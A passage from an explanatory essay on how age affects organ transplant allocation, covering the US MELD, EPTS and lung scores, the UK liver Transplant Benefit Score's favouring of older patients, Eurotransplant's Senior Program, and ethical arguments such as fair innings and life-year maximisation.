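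The time horizon can therefore matter as much as the aim. Lee, Johnston and Oniscu (2020), in *The trials and tribulations of liver allocation*, warn that a longer horizon risks discriminating against older patients, as several benefit-based proposals for kidneys did. In the example, a short horizon works against younger patients because most of the years they would gain come after it ends.

Each aim has drawbacks. Ranking patients by urgency alone can send organs to people too ill to live long with them. After the United States began ranking liver patients by MELD in 2002, deaths on the waiting list fell, but Lee and colleagues report a small rise in deaths soon after transplant. Ranking by survival after transplant alone can favour people who could have waited safely. Ranking by benefit avoids both problems in principle, but it requires predicting survival both with and without a transplant.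 Survival without one is hard to predict because the sickest patients usually receive a transplant first, so the records seldom show how long they would otherwise have lived.

### MELD 3.0 and urgency

Dialysis can keep a patient with kidney failure alive for years, but liver failure has no equivalent treatment. This is a strong reason to rank liver patients by urgency. MELD scores run from 6 to 40, and OPTN treats a higher score as a higher risk of death on the waiting list. Kim and colleagues published the current version, MELD 3.0, in 2021:

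MELD 3.0 = 6 + 4.56 ln B + 9.09 ln R + 11.14 ln C + 0.82S − 0.24S ln B + 1.85L − 1.83L ln C + 1.33F

Here ln is the natural logarithm. B and C are the levels of bilirubin and creatinine in the blood, and R is the INR, which measures how slowly the blood clots. S is 137 minus the sodium level, L is 3.5 minus the albumin level, and F is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Each blood measurement has upper or lower limits. For instance, OPTN reduced the upper limit for creatinine from 4.0 to 3.0 mg/dL, so higher values add nothing more to the score.

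A woman with a bilirubin of 4 mg/dL, a sodium of 133 mmol/L, an INR of 1.5, a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL and an albumin of 3 g/dL has a MELD score of 22. A man with the same results scores 21. Each would have the same score at 35 or 72, because the MELD formula has no age term. Age only determines which score is used. OPTN uses MELD for patients aged 12 and over, and PELD, which does include age, for younger children.

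Age may still affect MELD scores indirectly. Muscle produces creatinine, so a person with little muscle can have worse kidney function than their creatinine level indicates. According to Merck Manuals' *MELD 3.0 Score Including Serum Albumin*, differences in creatinine could give women lower scores than men with otherwise identical risk factors, and MELD 3.0 accounts for this. Older people often lose muscle, but the formula has no similar correction for them, so some may score lower than their illness warrants.

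HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes another urgency score that researchers have proposed for hearts. It uses five laboratory values and four devices that support the heart, with no separate input for age. The researchers used it to re-rank the candidates for 45,530 donor hearts. Under the current system, 11.2 per cent of the candidates ranked first died within six weeks if they did not get a transplant. Under the proposed score the figure was 15.7 per cent, so it put sicker people at the top.

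### EPTS for a 72-year-old and a 35-year-old

The US kidney score, EPTS, aims at survival after a transplant. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) gives a formula with four facts about the patient: age, diabetes, time on dialysis and any earlier organ transplant. With shorter names for the variables, it is:

Raw EPTS = 0.047A − 0.015DA + 0.398T − 0.237DT + 0.315 ln(Y + 1) − 0.099D ln(Y + 1) + 0.130Z − 0.348DZ + 1.262D

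A is the patient's age in years minus 25, or zero if the patient is younger than 25. D is 1 if the patient has diabetes, T is 1 if the patient has had an earlier transplant, and Z is 1 if the patient has not started dialysis; otherwise each is zero. Y is the number of years the patient has been on dialysis.

The 72-year-old has spent a year on dialysis. If she has no diabetes and no earlier transplant, her raw EPTS score depends only on her age and her time on dialysis. The table compares her score on her 72nd birthday with that of a patient with the same history on their 35th birthday. OPTN's *EPTS Mapping Table* (2025) converts each raw score into a percentage by comparing it with the scores of all adults on the kidney waiting list at the end of 2024.

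| | 72-year-old | 35-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Age term | 0.047 × 47 = 2.209 | 0.047 × 10 = 0.470 |
| Dialysis term | 0.315 × ln 2 = 0.218 | 0.315 × ln 2 = 0.218 |
| Raw EPTS | 2.427 | 0.688 |
| EPTS score | 65% | 5% |

A lower score is better. A score of 65 per cent means that about 65 per cent of the people on the list could expect to live longer after a transplant than the 72-year-old.

The weights come from a Cox model, a standard method for estimating how characteristics affect the risk of death over time. In this model, adding 0.047 to the raw score multiplies the risk of death at any given moment by e^0.047, or about 1.05, so each year of age after 25 adds about 5 per cent to that risk in a patient without diabetes. Over the 37 years between these two patients, the increases compound to a risk 5.7 times as high.

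For patients without diabetes, a previous transplant has the same effect on the score as being eight and a half years older, and ten years on dialysis has the same effect as being 16 years older. Diabetes has a larger effect, and would raise the 35-year-old's score from 5 to 27 per cent, the same increase as 22 extra years of age.

The 72-year-old's sound heart and good mobility don't affect her score. SRTR, the US transplant registry, developed EPTS at the request of OPTN's kidney committee, which wanted only four factors to keep the score simple and transparent. OPTN argues that this limit reduced accuracy only slightly. It puts the score's c-statistic at 0.69, which means roughly that the score correctly predicts which of two randomly chosen recipients will live longer 69 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time. A model using every available factor reached about 0.72.

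Those figures support using EPTS to separate broad groups, but they are a poor basis for a final judgment about one person. OPTN cautions that the score distinguishes patients at opposite ends of the range better than it distinguishes clinically similar patients. A fit 72-year-old and a frail one with the same dialysis history would get the same score.

### What a score of 65 per cent changes

EPTS affects how patients are ranked for some kidneys, but it does not remove anyone from the waiting list. OPTN uses it only when a donor's kidney scores 20 per cent or less on the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), which estimates how long a kidney is likely to last (lower is better). These kidneys make up about a fifth of kidney allocations.

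For the best kidneys, candidates with an EPTS of 20 per cent or less have priority over the others. Scores of 21 per cent and 99 per cent have the same effect. Distance from the donor generally matters more than EPTS, so a patient with a high score at a hospital within 250 nautical miles of the donor ranks ahead of most patients farther away. Within each EPTS group, the order depends on points for waiting time, immune compatibility and other factors.

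The 35-year-old would have priority over the 72-year-old for the best kidneys. The 72-year-old would still be eligible for them, though in practice few might reach her. Her EPTS would make no difference in the other four-fifths of allocations. The hypothetical hospital's refusal to list her is far more serious because it excludes her from every allocation.

A candidate can also lose priority while she waits, because OPTN's system recalculates each score every night. A patient who has just turned 52, has spent a year on dialysis, and has no diabetes or earlier transplant scores 20 per cent, which gives her priority. If she is still waiting a year later and her health is otherwise unchanged, she scores 25 per cent and loses that priority. Waiting earns her points within her new group, but for the best kidneys she now ranks behind everyone nearby with a score of 20 per cent or less.

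### How the US kidney rules came to use age

The older US system sometimes gave a young donor's kidney to an elderly recipient with few years to live, or an elderly donor's kidney to a young recipient who later needed another. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) describes the effort UNOS led from 2003 to replace that system. The account comes from David Robinson, a visiting scientist at Cornell University who studied the policy documents and interviewed ten experts, including the surgeon who chaired the committee behind the algorithm.

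Early revisions focused on life years from transplant (LYFT), the years of life a recipient would gain. Because LYFT measures benefit over a long horizon, it disadvantaged older patients, as Lee and colleagues describe. A 72-year-old could not gain the decades that a 35-year-old could, however successful her operation. A 2008 proposal to maximise LYFT would have consistently given younger recipients priority.

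The committee then considered a "20/80" plan. As Robinson describes it, the youngest fifth of kidneys would have gone to the youngest fifth of recipients. For the rest, donor and recipient could be no more than 15 years apart in age, so the 72-year-old could have received a kidney from a donor aged 57 or over. Robinson thinks this would have given older patients better access than the earlier proposal.

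The federal government objected that the plan's explicit use of age violated the Age Discrimination Act, which applies to programmes that receive federal money. Some members of the public made a related complaint. One patient with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys, argued that priority for the young penalised people who had looked after themselves. Healthy habits had delayed this patient's kidney failure, so the patient would have been older when joining the list and ranked lower under the proposed rules.

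The system that began in late 2014 dropped age matching and introduced the two EPTS groups. Stanford HAI says the new system kept age matching for the oldest fifth of kidneys, but OPTN's guide describes no such rule and says the system uses EPTS only for the kidneys likely to last longest.

The compromise limited how many kidneys age would affect, but it did much less to limit how heavily age counts for those kidneys. At 72, the age term alone is 2.209, which converts to an EPTS of 50 per cent, and no combination of the other three facts could bring her score near 20. Under the 2025 mapping table, nobody older than about 57 can get down to 20 per cent, whatever their health, so the formula has an implicit upper age limit for priority.

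### The Eurotransplant Senior Program

Since 1999, Eurotransplant's Senior Program has openly matched donors and recipients by age, offering kidneys from donors aged 65 or over to patients aged 65 or over. It offers them within a small area, which shortens the time each kidney spends in cold storage. The original design also ignored tissue type, which ordinary allocation tries to match.

*Prospective Age-Matching in Elderly Kidney Transplant Recipients* (Frei et al., 2008) compared 1,406 people who received kidneys through the programme between 1999 and 2004 with two groups who received theirs through ordinary allocation, including 446 people whose kidneys came from similarly old donors. The number of elderly donors doubled over the period, and waiting times in the programme fell.

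Kidneys in the programme spent an average of 11.9 hours in cold storage, compared with more than 17 under ordinary allocation. They were slow to start working in 29.7 per cent of recipients, compared with 36.2 per cent of those who got similarly old kidneys through the ordinary system. Rejection rates, however, were 5 to 10 per cent higher. Frei and colleagues concluded that the programme had not worsened patient or kidney survival.

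The researchers did not assign patients to the programme at random, and other changes could explain part of the rise in elderly donors. The comparison also cannot show whether a particular patient would live longer with an older kidney now or a younger one later. But a 72-year-old may benefit a lot from an early offer, because she could become too ill for surgery while she waits for a better one.

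The programme gives older patients faster access to kidneys that are likely to fail sooner. EPTS lowers older patients' rank for the best kidneys without reserving any others for them. An explicit age rule can therefore help older patients more than a formula that includes age among several factors, although this rule does not help a patient who is 64.

The United States may also make more use of older kidneys without matching by age. In January 2026, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, proposed rules to encourage the recovery and use of organs from older or sicker donors. The Independent's *Less-than-perfect organs for transplant list recipients is Medicare's latest proposal* notes that such a kidney could give an older patient time off dialysis, but that many transplant centres decline these organs even when they seem a good match on medical criteria. The proposal mainly concerns the organisations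 that recover organs, but patients benefit only if a hospital accepts the kidneys recovered.

### The US lung score

US lung allocation combines urgency and survival in one total, the Composite Allocation Score. It also includes points for patients who are hard to match, for children, for people who once donated an organ, and for a short distance between donor and hospital. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out the weights before and after an emergency change that took effect in May 2026:

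| Component | Points before | Points now |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over one year on the waiting list | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 15 | 14.17 |
| Registered before age 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Earlier living donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Distance from the donor | 10 | 15 |

For candidates aged 12 and over, two formulas turn the survival predictions into points:

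Urgency points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − W/365) − 1) / 24

Survival points = 23.61 × P / 1,826

W is the number of days a patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant, and P is the number she can expect to live during the five years after one. The survival formula is linear, so each extra year of expected life after a transplant adds 4.72 points. The urgency formula is a curve that rises steeply as W falls. A patient expected to live for half the year gets 3.9 points, while one expected to live for five weeks gets about 17.

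Age is an input to both predictions, so it has no fixed number of points, and its net effect differs between patients. If greater age raises a patient's risk of dying on the waiting list, it adds urgency points, and if it shortens her expected survival after the transplant, it reduces her survival points. Both models also include how far the patient can walk in six minutes and how well she functions day to day. Fitness could therefore improve a 72-year-old's score for a lung, but not her EPTS score for a kidney.

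Age directly affects the score only for candidates who joined the list before turning 18. They get 18.89 points, as many as an adult would get for four more years of expected survival.

A paper by Valapour and colleagues describes how OPTN chose the original weights. OPTN ran exercises that inferred people's priorities from their choices, and the researchers then simulated how different weights for urgency, survival and distance would affect deaths before and after transplant. The simulations could estimate the results of each set of weights, but someone still had to decide which results were preferable.

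In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, argued that the score already puts older patients with scarred lungs at a disadvantage because it gives so much weight to survival after transplant. They said that about 48 per cent of lung candidates are 60 or over, and nearly 9 per cent are 70 or over. They also feared that the emergency change would increase the disadvantage, because some of these patients depend on lungs from distant donors.

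The new formula penalizes distance much more than the weights alone suggest. Under the old rules, a patient whose hospital was 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than one whose hospital was 400 miles away. The gap is now 9 points, equivalent to almost two years of expected survival. But every candidate at the same hospital loses the same number of points for distance, whatever their age. Older patients would lose more only if they relied more on distant donors, and the two directors gave no figures on whether they do. The same change also slightly reduced the weight of survival after transplant, the directors' first complaint.

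Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, wanted OPTN to reverse the change. He suggested that if OPTN kept the 15 points for distance, it should take the extra 5 entirely from the priority for children. He also pointed out that the score applies only to patients already on the list, so it cannot correct a late referral or a hospital's reluctance to list someone.

### Where continuous distribution stands

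The lung score, in use since March 2023, was the first US example of continuous distribution, which ranks candidates by a single total instead of a series of categories. Under the kidney rules, a candidate whose EPTS rises from 20 to 21 per cent moves into a different group. With a continuous score, a small difference between patients would usually change their points only slightly. OPTN had been developing similar systems for other organs.

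That work stalled because the organisations that distribute organs were not always following the ranking. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, documented a rise in organs going to patients out of sequence, which coincided with the new lung policy. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency told OPTN to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had fixed the problem.

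OPTN's board made the emergency change to the lung score in November 2025 for the same reason. Giving distance more weight should send offers to fewer, nearer hospitals first, which makes the sequence easier to follow. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*, OPTN's own lung committee unanimously opposed the change because it feared that more of the most urgent patients would die waiting.

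HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) confirmed that the new lung weights were in effect and invited public comments until 3 July. The weights expire after 12 months, in May 2027, unless the board adopts or replaces them. HRSA's *August 2026 update* (2026) did not mention restarting continuous distribution for other organs, and no restart appears to have been announced by November. Kidney allocation still divides candidates into two groups at an EPTS of 20 per cent.

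## Why did the UK liver algorithm favour older patients?

If a UK hospital had put the 72-year-old woman on the waiting list for a liver, her age would probably have moved her up the ranking. The Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) favoured older patients because it predicted that they would die much sooner without a transplant than younger patients who were just as ill. It also counted survival only over the next five years, which left out most of the life a younger patient could gain.

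### How the score works

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation and allocation in the UK, introduced the TBS on 20 March 2018 as part of its National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS). Before then, the UK offered livers to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024).

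The TBS ranks patients afresh for each donated liver. As *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains, it uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The calculation has four steps:

1. Transplant centres send in current facts about each patient, such as age and blood test results.
2. A statistical model, which Allen and colleagues call M1, predicts how many days of the next five years the patient would live without a transplant.
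3. A second model, M2, predicts how many days of the same five years the patient would live with this particular liver.
4. The software subtracts the M1 prediction from the M2 prediction and ranks patients by the difference. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer, and the liver goes to the next patient if the centre declines it.

In mathematical terms, the score is the area between two survival curves:

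TBS = ∫ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt, from t = 0 to t = 1,826

S₁(t) is the predicted chance that the patient will be alive t days from now with the transplant, S₀(t) is the chance without it, and 1,826 is the number of days in five years. A patient equally likely to die today or live past five years would have a predicted survival of 913 days. Nobody can score more than 1,826, however long they might live.

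### Equally ill patients with different scores

In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) modelled the scores of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. All were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers combined the patients' ages and blood results with synthetic data, so the scores are simulated.

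By the usual measures, patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49. Both groups had a median UKELD of 56 and a median MELD of 16. The TBS nevertheless separated them widely:

| Median, in days | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25–49 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 | 26 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 | 598 |
| First row minus second row | 1,336 | 712 | 624 |
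| Reported TBS | 1,317 | 706 | 611 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the difference between two medians is not generally the median of the individual differences. They are close enough to show that most of the gap came from predicted survival without a transplant, which accounts for 598 of the 624 days, or about 96 per cent.

Because of this gap, older patients with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to expect an offer, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which means very severe disease.

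Some difference between the age groups is realistic, since older people are generally less likely to survive a serious illness. But Attia and colleagues warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might have made the predictions inaccurate. For example, if physicians had usually given transplants to the sickest young patients quickly, few of those patients would have died on the list, and a model fitted to the records could underestimate young people's risk of dying while waiting.

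### What the five-year limit left out

The five-year limit removed a younger patient's main advantage, the chance of living for decades with a new liver. It would not favour older patients by itself, because two people with identical predictions get identical scores, whatever their ages.

Narayanan and colleagues point out that about 85 per cent of recipients survive for five years, so the predicted survival with a transplant was about 4.5 years for most groups. Because M2 gave similar results for nearly everyone, M1 largely determined the ranking. The score was supposed to measure benefit, but it therefore worked much like an urgency score, although it gave age a heavy weight, unlike MELD.

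Removing the limit could reverse the order, as it did for the invented patients in the previous section. Over five years, 70-year-old Ann gained 2.5 years and 30-year-old Carl gained none, but over a lifetime Carl gained 4 years and Ann still gained 2.5.

Real patients may not differ in the same way. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had transplants with patients who did not, over a longer period. The average gain was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69 and 3.7 years at 70 or over. On those figures, a longer horizon would bring patients in their thirties and forties about level with those in their fifties and sixties. However, these averages also stop at a time limit, so they omit some of the years that the youngest patients gain. The patients who did not get transplants may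 also have differed from those who did in ways that affected survival.

The score was designed to predict how many days a patient would live during the next five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's stated aim was slightly different. Its allocation policy defines transplant benefit as the difference between a patient's expected survival with and without a particular liver, with no time limit. In its public description of the scheme, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the agency said it expected more life-years from the available livers.

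The developers chose five years because their follow-up data went no further. That limit justifies caution about predicting whether a 30-year-old will live to 65, but it doesn't make five-year survival a good substitute for lifetime survival, especially when the error always disadvantages the same group.

Narayanan and colleagues argue that people often look for unfairness in a model's inputs when the target variable matters more. The published list of 28 factors included age, but it did not show whether being older raised or lowered a patient's priority, or that the calculation covered only five years.

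### The error about cancer

The TBS's second fault was that it predicted patients with liver cancer would live longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without cancer. This lowered the predicted benefit for patients with cancer, and therefore their scores. They rarely received livers through the TBS in its first three years, excluding the period when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the scheme.

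The developers used separate models for patients with and without cancer, and fitted them to different groups of people. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients in the cancer data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable by itself, and its weights were open to inspection, but the problem became visible only when someone simulated a population of patients and compared the results. The developers could easily have found it before the launch by testing the same imaginary patient with and without cancer.

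Five of the researchers behind the 2024 age study described the fault in a letter to *The Lancet* in March 2023, and other clinicians defended the scheme. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and co-authors replied that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. In another reply, Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD has its own problems with cancer patients. Raj's argument could justify making some cancer patients wait, and it helps explain why people with cancer might live longer on the list on average. But it does not explain why adding a tumour to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen their life.

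NHS Blood and Transplant had already changed the models twice by then, but neither change removed the five-year limit. Its October 2025 statistical report, *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, records that the agency updated the estimates behind the TBS on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023, after discussion with the scheme's monitoring committee, the agency also stopped taking into account whether patients without cancer were in hospital.

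The agency's report also describes an ordinary software error. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes caused an untested change in the liver scheme, which altered how many patients appeared in the ranking. Staff removed the change eight days later.

### Did fewer people die waiting?

The main defence of the TBS is that it prevented deaths. Before it was introduced, researchers simulated several ways of allocating livers. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in these simulations, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most life-years across the population.

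Attia and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell after 2018. They also say that death rates became equal across age groups as livers went to older patients instead of younger ones. This suggests that older people had previously been more likely to die while waiting, so part of what looks like favouritism may have corrected an earlier disadvantage.

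The agency's figures over a longer period are more mixed. They count adults who died on the list, or whom hospitals removed because their condition had deteriorated:

| Time since joining the list | Before the scheme | Under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

Each range covers several yearly groups of patients. The best years under the scheme were clearly better than the years before it, but the worst were not. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, and national sharing of livers began at the same time as the TBS, so the figures can't be used to separate their effects. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better measure of need explain any lives saved, since M2 did so little to distinguish between patients.

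NHS Blood and Transplant found no significant change in survival one year after transplant. This is reassuring, because giving livers to sicker or older people could have reduced deaths on the waiting list while increasing deaths after surgery. The age mix of people receiving livers from donors after brain death changed significantly over the period, while the median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56.

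These averages don't show how young patients fared. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no one under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. A spokesperson for the agency disputed a similar claim about people under 40. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 received livers through the TBS, and another 285 by other routes.

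The figure of 133 disproves the claim that no young person could reach the top of the ranking, but it doesn't refute the complaint that young people had to be much sicker to get there. To address that complaint, the agency would need to compare young and old patients with the same severity of disease, as Attia and colleagues did.

### What physicians could change

Physicians could influence who received a liver at several points. For example, their centres supplied the data used to score each patient, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) requires centres to update it regularly so that the score reflects the patient's latest condition. If a patient deteriorated, the physician could therefore improve the patient's rank by reporting new test results promptly.

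A high score gave a patient the first chance of a liver but did not guarantee a transplant, because centres could decline the offer. Some did so repeatedly for the same person. Over the first 90 months, patients who received offers by name got a median of two, but 69 got 11 or more, and one got 34.

Physicians had much more freedom with livers from donors after circulatory death, meaning people who died after their heart stopped. The scheme still offered those livers to centres, and *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains that the centre then chooses the patient. Emergencies, children and people with certain less common conditions also had separate routes. Only about 36 per cent of the liver transplants in those 90 months (2,389 of 6,623) came from offers to patients on the main list ranked by the TBS.

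Physicians who thought a ranking on that list was wrong had no direct way to correct it. Narayanan and colleagues recount a November 2023 *Financial Times* investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who learned by accident that the TBS existed. Her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of it, and she found that they could not override the score and that she could not appeal. When she asked the National Health Service to explain, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

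Meredith eventually found a web calculator for the TBS, built by a team under Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who also co-wrote the age study. She could see from its results how strongly the score favoured older people, without needing to understand the regression models behind it.

Her doctors lacked knowledge of the system and the practical ability to intervene, two of the conditions for effective review described earlier. They could turn down a liver that the TBS offered her, but this didn't help her, because her complaint was that it would never offer her one. They might have found her a liver from a donor after circulatory death, if a suitable one reached their centre.

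Allowing overrides was technically possible. Between 27 March and 9 July 2020, because of the pandemic, the agency let centres consider a liver for any clinically urgent patient instead of only the person named in the offer. Making this permanent would have let physicians help patients like Meredith, but it would also have given each centre a reason to promote its own patients over sicker people elsewhere, which national ranking was meant to prevent. Correcting the score would have helped every young patient, including those whose doctors didn't know about the problem.

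### From the 2015 warning to the 2025 review

The agency had an early chance to correct it. In November 2014 a working group recommended that the Liver Advisory Group, which advises NHS Blood and Transplant, consider ranking patients by benefit. During consultation in 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned that a five-year limit would underestimate how many years younger people stood to gain. It also said that small livers went first to children and small adults, while other young adults would have to compete with everyone else, and that long waits would damage their prospects of a career and a family.

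It is unclear why the developers did not act on this. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the effect would be. A 2024 paper listed the five-year limit among the algorithm's weaknesses but still did not mention younger patients.

After the newspaper investigation and the age study, a formal review gave patients another chance to comment. The charity British Liver Trust said the purpose of the review was to decide whether to keep or change the scheme. On 14 April 2025 seven patient organisations sent the reviewers a joint submission, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). The organisations accepted that the scheme had reduced deaths, but asked the reviewers to reconsider how much weight the algorithm gave to age and to use the longer-term data that had since become available. They also asked for independent experts to check the algorithm and for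 a clear public explanation of it.

Their submission described the poor quality of life patients can have while waiting, a harm that neither M1 nor M2 was designed to measure. One patient, who received a transplant at 39, had waited more than three years and by the second year was too ill to work or do much besides nap on the sofa. A prediction that such a patient will survive the wait lowers their TBS, however poor their quality of life during it.

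The review committee's draft recommendations went a long way towards meeting these complaints. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties, describes the draft of September 2025. The committee proposed that:

- a score based on need should include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD;
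- age should not be an "unadjusted variable";
- patients should have a way to appeal against their priority;
- patients and others should have access to a tool for calculating scores.

The recommendation on age would allow age to remain in the score in some adjusted form. Moving from benefit to need would make the five-year limit on survival after transplant less important. But nearly all the age gap in the Edinburgh data came from predicted survival without a transplant, which is a measure of need. If the new score predicted need with the same weight on age, older patients would keep most of their advantage.

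Changes may also take time to implement. PSC Support was concerned that changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years. It wanted centres to keep choosing who receives livers from donors after circulatory death until a new scheme had proved fair. Some physicians had used that freedom to help patients whom the TBS disadvantaged.

In November 2025, statisticians were still examining the recommendations' likely effects, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The following month, the agency's medical director announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025) that the committee had finished its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the next phase. Mumford heads the agency's statistical studies of donation and transplantation, and Rowe co-wrote the *Lancet* letter about cancer and the study of age.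 A July 2026 paper on liver offers still described the TBS as the method in use, and the agency does not appear to have announced a date for replacing it.

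## Is it fair to refuse a transplant because of age?

A hospital can use a patient's age in three ways. It can set a fixed limit, such as refusing everyone over 70. It can use age to help predict how long a patient will live after a transplant. Or it can treat age as a moral reason to favour a younger patient, even when an older one would gain just as many years.

These practices need different justifications. A limit of 70 rules out a fit 72-year-old but not a frail 69-year-old. Older people do worse on average, but that is a poor defence of the limit if the hospital could have examined both patients. Age used as a predictor should matter less as other information improves. If a hospital knew exactly how long each patient would live, it would not need their ages to predict survival, but someone who thinks the young have a stronger claim to a transplant would still want to know them.

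The hypothetical hospital's model uses age as a predictor. But if the model gives age enough weight, no 72-year-old can reach the cut-off, and the hospital in effect has an age limit without anyone having had to justify it.

### The most years from each organ

One argument for refusing older patients is that each organ should add as many years of life as possible. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) compare this principle with others. They imagine a choice between saving one 20-year-old, who might live another 60 years, and three 70-year-olds, who would each live another 10. Maximising life-years favours the 20-year-old by 60 to 30, while saving the most lives favours the 70-year-olds.

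Maximising life-years gives age no moral weight of its own. A 72-year-old who would gain six years from a kidney ranks ahead of a 45-year-old who would gain five. Some versions also adjust for quality of life, which can further disadvantage older patients. Persad and colleagues describe a measure that counts ten years with moderately impaired mobility as 8.5 years in perfect health.

The main objection to this approach is that it ignores how many years each person has already had. If the 72-year-old gets the kidney, the 45-year-old will die much younger than she will. A defender can reply that a year is worth as much to one person as to another, so counting everyone's years equally is impartial. Persad and colleagues answer that equal treatment is owed to people rather than to years, and conclude that a fair system should consider life-years but not rely on them alone.

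### Priority for people who have had fewer years

The philosopher John Harris set out the "fair innings" argument in *The Value of Life* (1985). On this view, everyone has a claim to something like a normal lifespan, and any years after that are a bonus. Dying is a misfortune for an old person who wants to go on living, but dying young is both a misfortune and a tragedy.

The economist Alan Williams developed the idea in the 1990s. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* explains that he wanted to give more weight to years gained by people who would otherwise fall short of a fair innings. This weighting is more gradual than a threshold, which would treat patients of 30 and 69 alike but patients of 69 and 71 very differently. Williams thought older people, including himself, should give way, and *One and done?* quotes his call for "self-restraint by us elderly".

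*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* illustrates the intuition with a choice between giving 5 more years to a 40-year-old and 6 more to a 70-year-old. If both would otherwise die now, the younger patient would reach only 45 and the older 76. The article argues that the age at which people can expect to die matters here, not their present age.

It is hard to say how long a fair innings is. *Healthcare Priorities* considers defining it by experiences such as a few years of retirement or seeing one's grandchildren grow up, but people reach these at very different ages, and some don't want them. Participants in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, a study in which members of the public discussed the question at length, rejected the principle as arbitrary and unfair. A defender can reply that dying at 25 is still different from dying at 85, even if we are unsure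 whether 65 or 75 years is enough. In other studies, people chose between hypothetical patients, and their choices fitted fair innings better than the rival principles tested. People may answer differently when they have time to discuss a principle, and neither result can show whether the principle is fair.

Persad and colleagues include a version of this idea in their "complete lives system", which combines five principles: priority for younger people, prognosis, saving the most lives, lotteries and, only in public health emergencies, priority for people who can help save others. Ezekiel Emanuel, one of Persad's two co-authors, later co-wrote the essay on autonomous AI discussed earlier.

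Under their system, people aged roughly 15 to 40 have the best chance of getting an organ, and the chance falls with age after that. Infants rank below adolescents because adolescents have formed plans that need a long life and have received years of care and education. A young person with a very poor prognosis can rank lower too, because a transplant would not give them a complete life.

Persad and colleagues answer the objection that this is age discrimination by noting that everyone who is 65 was once 25. They accept that treating older people differently because of stereotypes would be ageist, but argue that doing so because they have already had more years would not be. This reply assumes that the number of years lived is the right thing to compare. Someone who has spent decades ill or in poverty may have had a long life but not a good one. Williams's version could account for this because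 he wanted a fair innings to reflect quality of life as well as length.

*Systemising triage*, a comparison of guidelines for rationing intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that only a few used fair innings. The Australian and New Zealand guideline favoured the younger patient when two patients had similar clinical priority. Spain's health ministry and Belgium's bioethics committee rejected the principle, which the Spanish ministry considered a violation of equal human dignity.

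### Planning for a whole life

The philosopher Norman Daniels defends some age rationing without claiming that older people have had their share. In *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988), he argues that people should judge a rule about age by how it affects whole lives. A rule that favours one race always disadvantages the others, but people who lived long enough under the same age rule would gain from it at one age and lose from it at another.

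Daniels asks how prudent people would spread a fair share of health care over their own lives if they did not know their age or state of health. Suppose there are enough kidneys for half the patients who need one, and half of those patients are under 70. A lottery would give each patient an even chance. An age limit of 70 would guarantee a kidney to every patient under 70 and deny one to the rest. A prudent planner might prefer the limit because it makes reaching 70 more likely, even though it makes living well beyond 70 less likely.

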